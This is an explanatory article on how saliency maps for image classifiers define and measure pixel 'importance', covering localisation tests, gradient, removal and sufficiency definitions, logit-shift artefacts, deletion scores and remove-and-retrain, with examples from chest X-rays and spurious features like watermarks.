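# Saliency maps and the meaning of an "important" pixel when a model uses unexpected features

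## What a saliency map claims, and why the claim needs a definition

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in an image and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "fountain" or "baseball bat". Most current classifiers are neural networks: large mathematical functions whose internal numbers a training procedure adjusts, over many labelled examples, until the outputs mostly match the labels. The network receives the image as an array of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns one number per class. These raw class scores go by the name of logits. They can take any value, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

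$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A change to an image can alter a class's probability without altering its logit. Suppose a network with only two classes gives an image a logit of 2 for "bat" and 0 for "umbrella", so the probability of "bat" is about 88%. If changing part of the image lowers the umbrella logit to −2 and leaves the bat logit at 2, the probability of "bat" rises to about 98%. Whether that part of the image mattered to the prediction depends on whether importance is measured by the logit or the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit when generating images to fit a class, because a fall in the other classes' logits is enough to raise a class's probability. It also used the logit for its saliency maps.

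A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score that is supposed to show how important it was to the model's prediction. A procedure that computes these scores from a model and an input is called an attribution method. The map usually appears as a black image with white pixels where the scores are high, or as a heatmap over the original image. Some methods produce scattered fine specks, while others produce a few soft blobs.

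Work on saliency maps has used the word "important" from the start. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on the class score. In the same year Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output to find which parts were "important for classification". A current textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), precisely defines a bright pixel in one kind of map as one where a small change would most change the prediction, but then glosses this as a pixel the network is "looking at". The gloss is imprecise because every pixel enters the calculation, so "looking at" has to refer to what the calculation does with the pixel, which could mean several things.

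### What people want the maps for

One use of a saliency map is to check a model before trusting it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who would likely accept a model's cancer diagnosis if she learned that it was based on the same patch of tissue she had picked out herself.

Saliency maps are also used to find faults in models. Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) compares two models that tell cats from dogs. They do about equally well on a first test set of 50 images, but on a second set, one of them labels nearly everything a dog. Every cat photograph in its training data had a watermark in the corner, and the model had learned to detect watermarks. Most of the brightest pixels in its saliency maps are in that corner, so someone who had only the first test set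 could still have caught the problem.

People also hope to learn from models. If a network predicts a disease better than doctors can, a map might reveal something in the tissue that nobody had thought to examine. Haufe and colleagues list such scientific discovery among the standard promises, along with identifying targets for intervention, which are things people could change to get a better outcome.

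Feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, is popular. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of the 34, 24 had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. When asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 ticked "I did not know how to check the explanation quality". The sample is small and mostly academic.

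### The baseball bat

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, show why it is hard to check a saliency map. A classifier correctly labels a photograph from a baseball game "baseball bat". Photographs of bats usually also show a hitter, and often a glove, so a network that had learned to rely on the hitter and the glove could do well on such photographs without using the bat at all. The correct map for that network would highlight the hitter and the glove but not the bat. A map that highlighted the bat would be wrong about the network, even though it is the map a person would expect.

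Kim and colleagues also describe a stranger model that relies on the glove when a hitter is present and on the bat itself otherwise, so the right map changes from one photograph to the next. The task description, "find the bat", fits all of these models equally well. High test accuracy doesn't distinguish them either if the test photographs contain the same hitters and gloves as the training photographs.

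The hypothetical bat model has a real counterpart. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied a network that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. In its training data, 99% of the images with a racket also contain a person, compared with 54% of images overall. The network found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without. That gap might have another cause, such as the size of the rackets in the image. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) raises this possibility for cups in sports stadiums, which may be too small to detect once software has shrunk the image. Plumb and colleagues got stronger evidence that the network relies on people by hiding them and leaving the racket unchanged, which changed the prediction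 63% of the time.

Hiding people behind grey boxes gives the network an unnatural image, and the box itself could cause some of the changes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) instead used real photographs that contain an accompanying feature but not the object itself. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, still consistently assigned these photographs to the object's class.

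Plumb and colleagues also print a saliency map for one tennis photograph. The network misses the racket when the player is covered, and still reports a racket when the racket is covered. Yet a person might well conclude from the map that the network isn't using the player. The researchers chose this single picture to make a point, so it is weak evidence of how often maps mislead, but it does show that the bat problem can arise with an ordinary network and a widely used method.

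### The circle

People want a saliency map because they don't know which features of the input a model's output depends on or how those features combine. But they would already need to know this to check the map. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why people cannot judge such explanations by eye: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

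In his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar gives a well-known network a photograph of ramen, which it classifies as "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One saliency method highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Another highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the eggs and chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. Molnar concludes that nobody knows, and that there is no ground truth to check against.

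Researchers can avoid this circularity in some cases by building a model whose reasoning they know in advance, as Kim and colleagues did with synthetic images of letters and boxes, or by intervening on the image, as in the tennis experiment. But covering a region to test its importance assumes that a region is important if covering it makes a difference. Haufe and colleagues find that many attribution methods are more directly circular, because they define importance only as whatever score the algorithm produces. Their example is LIME, a popular method whose inventors never said which features it should highlight. The output of such a method can't be judged correct or incorrect, because there is no separate definition of importance to check it against.

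### Faithful, plausible, spurious, unexpected

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model does, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that the worst outcome is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on.

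An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words, and they would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier works. It can also be hard to tell from a map that a model uses an unexpected feature. Google PAIR give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour, and its maps highlight the face and body, where a person would also look.

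In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, five of the 34 respondents had not evaluated their explanations and assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. These respondents treated plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. That inference fails when the model uses unexpected features, which is when a saliency map would be most useful.

A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, like the watermark on the cats or a hospital tag on an X-ray. Someone has to judge whether a connection is meaningful. The study *Addressing Weak Decision Boundaries in Image Classification* (2023) used heatmaps to link the class "ballplayer" to three objects: a person, a bench and a baseball glove. A glove seems a fair clue to a ballplayer and a bench a poor one, but no algorithm made that distinction, and the study calls such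 decisions highly subjective.

An unexpected feature is one that the model uses but the person reading the map did not anticipate. A spurious feature can still be expected, because spuriousness depends on the feature and the task, not on the reader. For example, a radiologist who has heard about hospital tags may expect a model to exploit them, but they are still spurious. The watermark was spurious and also unexpected, at least to the first person who opened the map.

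A feature can also be unexpected and sound. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a network that predicts patients' survival from microscope slides of their tumours. The researchers grouped small patches of the slides by the network's internal representations and inspected the group most strongly associated with high predicted risk. It showed small clusters of tumour cells against fat tissue. Pathologists had not defined this feature for the network in advance, according to *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (2026). A later meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026), found that the feature overlaps substantially with a marker that pathologists identify by eye, and judged contact between tumour and fat to be biologically meaningful. The original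 study left unclear why the feature predicts survival. The researchers found it by clustering patches, so the discovery is evidence that networks can pick up such features, but not that saliency maps will reveal them.

### Two regions, two models

So far the trouble has looked like ignorance: if only someone could see inside the network, the right map would follow. A small example removes the ignorance. Reduce the photograph to two regions, the hitter and the glove, and write $h$ and $g$ for whether each is present (1) or absent (0). Model A outputs "bat" only if both are present. Model B outputs "bat" if at least one is. With 1 for "bat" and 0 for "no bat", the models are

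$$f_A(h,g) = hg, \qquad f_B(h,g) = h + g - hg$$

| Hitter | Glove | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bat | bat |
| 1 | 0 | no bat | bat |
| 0 | 1 | no bat | bat |
| 0 | 0 | no bat | no bat |

The image contains both the hitter and the glove, so both models output "bat". Which region is important?

Nothing about either model is hidden here. The table gives the output for every possible input, and the question still has no obvious answer. The formulas treat hitter and glove alike, so a rule that consults only the formulas cannot rank one above the other. But it could call both important, or neither, and it could give Model A and Model B the same map or different ones. Model A needs the pair. Model B would have managed with either, and it isn't clear whether that makes both regions important or makes each of them dispensable. More facts about the models won't help. What's missing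 is a definition, and researchers have offered, or assumed, five kinds of answer:

1. A region is important if the task calls for it, so a good map marks what a person would use, which here means the bat and neither of the two regions.
2. A region is important if the model's output depends on it, in the sense that altering it or taking it away changes the output, or that keeping it alone preserves the output.
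3. A region's importance is its share of the output, measured from a baseline (a reference input such as a black image), and the shares of all the regions add up to the total difference.
4. A region is important only if it carries information about the true label in the data, whatever weight the model gives it.
5. "Important" has no meaning until someone states the question that the map should answer, and different questions call for different scores.

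## Important as what the task requires: judging maps by the expected region

The simplest way to judge a saliency map is to have an annotator outline the expected region, which is the part of the image that a competent person would use for the task. The more closely the map matches the outline, the better it is. Taken literally, this makes importance depend only on the task and the image, so the two hitter-and-glove models would have the same correct map.

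Most researchers use the expected region only as a stand-in for what the model relies on, which they can't observe. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) define a map's quality as its agreement with an expert's outline, and they acknowledge that this is a proxy. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for saliency maps, describes good methods as highlighting the regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". Highlighting influential regions and matching human reasoning are separate aims that coincide only if the model reasons as a person would.

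### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a test that they called the pointing game. The tester names an object that is in the photograph, asks the attribution method for a map of that class, and finds the highest-scoring pixel. If the pixel falls on the object, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each class of object,

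$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over classes. The researchers widened each annotated region by 15 pixels, so that methods with coarse maps would not lose too many points at the edges. Whether the network classified the photograph correctly makes no difference to the score. By 2022, Kim and colleagues counted the pointing game among the predominant ways to evaluate saliency methods.

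Zhang and colleagues also scored a rule that always points at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, this rule scored 69.5%. Their own method scored 85.1% on the best of three networks, but an older method scored 68.1% on another, slightly below the centre rule. The game is harder on COCO, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. There the centre rule scored 27.7% and the new method at most 53.8%.

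Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures: a map for "sink" that marks the faucet, and a map for "skis" that marks the ski poles. They explain that faucets and sinks often appear together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the faucet. But if the network does recognise sinks by their faucets, the map is correct. Elsewhere in the paper, a map for "father" mostly marks a child, and the researchers conclude that the classifier's understanding of "father" may depend on a child being present. Both the sink map and the father map mark something that tends to accompany the object, but the researchers treated the first as an error and the second as a discovery about the network.

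### Overlap

A hit takes only one well-placed pixel. Intersection over union, or IoU, compares whole regions. If $M$ is the set of pixels that the map marks and $E$ is the expected region, then

$$\text{IoU}(M,E) = \frac{|M \cap E|}{|M \cup E|}$$

The IoU is 1 if the two regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose a photograph of a sink is divided into 100 equal squares, and the outline of the sink covers 20 of them. A map marks 15 squares, 10 of them inside the outline. The two regions together cover 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 squares, so the IoU is 10/25 = 0.4. Researchers commonly count a map as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one fails, even though two thirds of the squares it marks are inside the outline. A map that marks 15 squares around the faucet, with one inside the outline, scores 1/34, or about 0.03.

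The two tests can give conflicting results. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows an X-ray on which a map has an IoU of 0.078 but still counts as a hit.

IoU also needs a cut-off, the score at which a pixel counts as marked, because most maps contain graded scores. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, with the scores in each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. LIME ranked fourth at a cut-off of 0.3 and first at 0.7. Its own IoU was about 0.157 both times, but the IoU of the methods that had ranked above it dropped below that. Aksoy proposes combining the IoU at 19 cut-offs into a single score, which makes the ranking less arbitrary but still judges maps against the expert's outline.

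### The case for the expected region

For everyday photographs, the annotations already exist. The pointing game used the boxes and outlines that came with VOC07 and COCO. Researchers can run the test on an ordinary network and real images, which avoids the unnatural images created by covering parts of a picture. Tests in which the model's reasoning is known, by contrast, need a specially built model or dataset. In medicine, however, Saporta and colleagues call expert outlines time-consuming and expensive to obtain.

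High test accuracy gives some reason to think that the expected region is the right standard. If a network finds sinks in thousands of new photographs, the obvious explanation is that it has learned what sinks look like. But as with the baseball bat, the strength of this argument depends on the test set. High accuracy would be decent evidence that the network recognises sinks if the sinks in the test set had no faucets, but very little evidence if they did.

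Medicine also offers a practical argument. If a map marks the base of the lung, a radiologist can look there again and decide whether she agrees, but a mark on the corner of the film gives her no clinical finding to check. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* gives this reason for wanting heatmaps and adds that a physician might see that the model is focusing on an irrelevant spot. This second use needs a map that marks the irrelevant spot when the model relies on it, and such a map would do badly in the pointing game.

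### Chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined them again, so the researchers could compare how well the maps matched the first two radiologists' outlines with how well the second group's outlines did. For the main comparison, they kept only images where the network had correctly detected the finding, so that a wrong diagnosis would not count against the map.

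Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late layer of the network, got the best results. Its map was only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. On average, the map's overlap (IoU) with the reference outlines was 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists managed, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The largest gap in overlap was 76.2%, for lung lesions. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two of the ten findings. The radiologists' outlines didn't closely match the reference outlines either. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

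Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, were one of the ten findings, and the network detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Yet Grad-CAM's average IoU for support devices was 0.163, and its brightest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network might have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or a 14-by-14 map might be too coarse to outline a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues found that maps did worse on small and elongated findings in general, which makes the second explanation more likely, but their data can't rule out the first.

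In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran four tests on eight saliency methods, using two collections of chest X-rays. Every method failed at least one test. Only one test compared maps with the location of the abnormality. Another checked whether the map changed when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, as it should if it reflects what the network learned. The other two checked whether maps stayed similar when the researchers trained the same kind of network again, or a different kind on the same task.

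These studies used networks that are now old. Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger networks produce better-placed maps, using five attribution methods and eleven networks with between 6.9 million and 302.8 million parameters. One of their scores is the fraction of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the outline. In 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes from the same family, the largest network did significantly better in 11, and there was no significant difference in 48.

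The scores were also low in absolute terms. A random map should score, on average, the fraction of the image inside the outline. For photographs of pets that fraction is 29.7%, and the networks' average scores ran from 29% to 46% depending on the method. For pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, the outline covers only 1.4% of the X-ray, and the scores ran from 0.9% to 3.3%. The networks still detected pneumothorax fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.87.

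Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the outlines. They also point out that with such small outlines, a slight misplacement greatly lowers the score. A third possibility is that the networks use the trapped air and the maps fail to show it. The localisation score is near chance in all three cases.

### One score for the model and the map

Saporta and colleagues describe the difficulty by combining a model that looks at the relevant region, or one that doesn't, with a map that reflects the model properly, or one that doesn't. For the sink, the combinations are:

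| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Network uses the sink** | Marks the sink; high score | Low score, unless it lands on the sink anyway |
| **Network uses the faucet** | Marks the faucet; low score | High score if it marks the sink, otherwise low |

Saporta and colleagues note that low scores like the ones they found could come from a bad model, an unfaithful map, or both. They worry most that people will reject a sound model because of a bad map. A high score is ambiguous too, since always pointing at the centre of the image gets 69.5% on VOC07 without using the network at all.

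Real products can also have unfaithful maps. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to spot. A commercial prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6% on the altered images, but its saliency map did not change. A map that marked the right part of the lung before the alteration would therefore have kept its localisation score while the diagnoses got worse.

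A little geometry makes the ambiguity exact. Suppose that what the network relies on can be drawn as a region $R$, and define the distance between two regions as $d(X,Y) = 1 - \text{IoU}(X,Y)$. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$d(M,E) \le d(M,R) + d(R,E)$$

A localisation test measures the left side. On the right, $d(M,R)$ is how far the map is from what the network uses, and $d(R,E)$ is how far what the network uses is from what a person expects. The faucet map had an IoU of 0.03 with the sink, so the two distances on the right add up to at least 0.97. The test does not measure how much of that total comes from each distance.

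The same inequality also limits how well a high-scoring map can match what the network uses. Suppose a map has an IoU of 0.9 with the annotator's outline of the sink, and the network relies only on the part of the faucet outside that outline. Then the map's IoU with what the network uses can be at most 0.1, so a map that nearly matches the outline is almost as wrong about the network as the outline itself.

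Researchers sometimes compare attribution methods on the same network, as Aksoy did, so that any difference in score comes from the methods. But the method whose maps come closest to $E$ scores highest, so if the network uses the faucet, a faithful method will score lower than one that marks the sink.

### Testing the pair

A defender of localisation tests can accept all of this and reply that the tests assess the model and the map together. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system gets both, so it has good reason to ask whether the two together mark the disease.

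This reply works for a limited purpose. If a network and an attribution method score well on X-rays like the hospital's own, we can reasonably expect them to mark the right tissue on new ones. A radiologist can then use the map to find tissue to examine herself. She can't infer that the network based its diagnosis on that tissue, so the score gives her little reason to expect the network to keep working at another hospital, where tags and equipment may differ. If the pair scores badly, she shouldn't use the map to decide where to look, but she also shouldn't conclude that the network has learned something spurious.

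The localisation score is more informative when there is separate evidence about either the network or the attribution method. If experiments have shown that the network relies on the expected region, then $d(R,E)$ is small, and a low score is evidence that the map is unfaithful. If the attribution method has proved faithful on similar networks, a low score is evidence that the network relies on something other than the expected region.

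Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to detect or outline abnormalities if the goal is to locate them. Such a network usually needs many expert outlines for training, whereas a saliency map needs only a classifier trained on labels for whole images. That makes saliency maps attractive in medicine, although someone still has to draw enough outlines to test them.

Localisation tests are least suitable for finding unexpected features. If the network uses something the annotator didn't think to outline, a map that correctly marks it loses points, whether the feature is a hospital tag or a real sign of disease that nobody had noticed. A developer who chooses the attribution method with the best localisation score may therefore reject the one that would have revealed the feature.

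## Important as what changes the output: gradients, removal and sufficiency

On one view, a pixel is important if changing it changes the model's output. For example, to find out whether a network recognises sinks by their faucets, someone can cover the faucet and run the network again. If the prediction is no longer "sink", the faucet mattered, whether or not an annotator would have included it in the sink's outline. The definition doesn't depend on what people expect the model to use, so a hospital tag in a chest X-ray can be as important as a lung. Anyone with access to the network can check a claim about importance by making the change and looking at the result.

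The difficulty is that there are several ways to change a pixel. Researchers have mostly changed it very slightly, removed it, or kept it and removed everything else.

### Three ways to change an image

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for an image $x$, which may be the logit or the probability of a class. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one pixel value $x_i$ changes slightly, and a gradient map shows its size at each pixel:

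$$G_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivated this map with a linear model, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function with the gradient as its weights approximates it for images very close to the one in question. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of its three gradients. The whole map takes very little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

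Removal, or occlusion, makes a large change instead. Let $U$ be a region, and let $x_{\setminus U}$ be the image after some filler, such as grey, has replaced that region. The removal score is the output that the model loses:

$$D_U(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus U})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* moved a grey square across photographs. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead, because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

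Sufficiency tests the opposite change. Let $x_U$ be the image with only the region $U$ kept and filler everywhere else. The region is sufficient if

$$f(x_U) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, such as a probability of 0.99. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, search for minimal sufficient subsets, which are sets of pixels that reach the threshold with nothing to spare.

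The gradient and the removal score can disagree even for a linear model. Suppose the model gives a weight of 3 to a black pixel, which has a value of 0. The gradient is then 3. Replacing the pixel with black changes nothing, so the removal score is 0. Replacing it with mid-grey, which has a value of 0.5, raises the output by 1.5, so the removal score is −1.5.

### The hitter and the glove

The two small models of the baseball photograph show how much depends on the choice. Write $x_1$ for the hitter and $x_2$ for the glove. Model A needs both and Model B needs at least one:

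$$f_A = x_1x_2, \qquad f_B = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

The gradient for the hitter is $x_2$ in Model A and $1 - x_2$ in Model B. Both regions are present in the photograph, so the gradient is 1 in Model A and 0 in Model B. The glove has the same gradient as the hitter in each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each region | 1 | 0 |
| Output lost by removing one region | 1 | 0 |
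| Output from one region alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output lost by removing both regions | 1 | 1 |

Model A requires both regions, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. In Model B either region is sufficient by itself, so covering one at a time would leave the output unchanged and produce a blank map, although the output depends entirely on those two regions.

Removal and sufficiency tests can each miss an unexpected feature that the other reveals. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" if it detects either a watermark or a cat's face. Covering the watermark on a photograph of a cat doesn't change the output, so a removal map gives no sign that the network uses watermarks. Keeping only the watermark would reveal that it does. If the network instead requires both features, covering the watermark reveals its use, but keeping only the watermark does not.

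The removal and sufficiency scores use only the outputs for regions that are fully present or fully absent, whereas the gradient depends on how the output changes between those extremes. The formula $x_1^2x_2^2$ has the same four outputs as Model A, but its gradient for each region is 2. A gradient can also be zero for a region that the output depends on. If the output varies with the glove as $1-(1-x_2)^2$, it levels off as $x_2$ approaches 1, so the gradient there is 0, even though removing the glove takes the output from 1 to 0.

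### Noisy gradients

Gradient maps of real networks tend to look like scattered specks, and the specks can change a lot when the image changes a little. SmoothGrad tries to reduce this by adding random noise $\eta_j$ to the image $J$ times and averaging the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\nabla f(x+\eta_j)$$

The result describes how the model behaves around the image instead of exactly at it.

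Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, traced the instability to curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. For a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, they showed that moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the gradient by at most

$$\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

so a network with less curvature should have steadier maps. They tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, this concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels. It also lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%, and it made the maps less stable relative to the network's output. A smoothing step inside the network recovered some of that stability, and 65 participants in a study found the resulting maps more trustworthy.

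These maps describe a different network, though, so a hospital that already has a classifier with messy gradient maps can't explain it by training a second classifier with tidy ones. The participants' ratings are also evidence about how plausible the maps look, not how faithful they are to the network.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

A more basic objection applies to gradients of logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take a network with logits $S_k(x)$ and add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to each of them. The softmax cancels the addition:

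$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^g\,e^{S_c}}{e^g\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

Every probability stays the same for every image, so the two networks are the same classifier. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. If $g$ is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will probably dominate the gradient map for every class, although it has no effect on any prediction. Another choice of $g$ could cancel the gradient at a hospital tag, hiding the tag from the map.

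*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a widely used network, using a photograph with a soccer ball. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

Someone altered that network deliberately. Ordinary training might never produce anything like it, but doesn't prevent it either. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so training puts no pressure on the network to relate such shifts to image features systematically.

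That makes it puzzling that ordinary gradient maps often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits double as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained some networks to make that implicit model more accurate and others to make it less accurate. The first group's gradients were better at picking out pixels whose removal did little harm. Even when the pixels were removed from an ordinary network's input, these gradients picked them out better than that network's own gradients did. If they are right, a logit gradient may partly show what a typical bat photograph looks like, which isn't the same as what the network uses to tell bats from umbrellas.

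The usual reply is to differentiate something that the shift can't affect. The difference between two logits will do, since $g$ cancels, and so will the probability. The gradient of the probability of class $c$ works out as

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_{k\ne c}\alpha_k\nabla S_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1-P_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one, so the $\nabla g$ terms cancel. The formula compares the chosen class with the other classes and gives the most weight to the most likely of them.

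Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated earlier experiments on this reply. They changed images slightly along the gradient of either the logit or the weighted comparison. The first change raised the logit, and the second raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested bird photographs for which the network gave its second choice a probability above 10%. On average, the second choice held 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. Keeping the pixels that a logit-based map marked in its favour and blurring the rest raised this share to 0.461. Doing the same with a probability-based map raised it to 0.759.

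The logit-based maps for the two species looked much alike, while the probability-based maps were nearly opposites. Both kinds of map could be right, because feathers may raise the logits of both species while a stripe on the wing favours one over the other. Someone who asks why the network chose this species needs the probability-based map, which could leave out the feathers.

Using probabilities doesn't fully protect the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, very rapid ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient at a pixel can change by 10. A removal score based on the loss would change by no more than 0.002. The best reason to prefer removal to gradients is that removal, which makes a large change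 to the image, is much less sensitive to such ripples.

### What goes in the hole

When pixels are removed, the network may be reacting to the filler, a problem that came up with the grey boxes over the tennis players. Some filler is unavoidable because the network needs a number in every position. Black, blur and random colours also produce images unlike those in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took a network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it.

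This is a problem for deletion scores, which researchers use to compare attribution methods. A deletion score replaces pixels in order of their scores in the map, starting with the highest, and tracks how far the output falls. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the score for one image is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

and the final score is the average over many images. Insertion scores start with a blank or blurred image and add the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map should make the output rise quickly. Deletion is thus a test of removal, and insertion is a test of sufficiency. Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first also tests sufficiency, since it leaves the highest-scoring ones in place.

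*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied deletion scores to four attribution methods and a simple edge detector on CIFAR-10. When the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, the top method depended on what replaced them. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value came first with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. When the lowest-scoring pixels were deleted first, the ranking of the methods reversed, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was one of the two best.

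Some disagreement between the two orders is reasonable, because removal and sufficiency are different questions, as Model B shows. The edge detector's success is harder to justify. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and greying those out loses little information. They add that replacing pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast without erasing it.

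The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the best result was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat 0.65 as the minimum. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and don't claim that deletion scores are always this unreliable. But anyone who reads that one method beats another on deletion should at least ask which filler and order produced the result.

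### Training a new network

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the filler problem by retraining. Their test, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

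The network has now been trained on images containing the filler, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the map marked useful pixels. Plain gradients and two other basic methods did no better than marking pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random.

However, the test no longer examines the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the score as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

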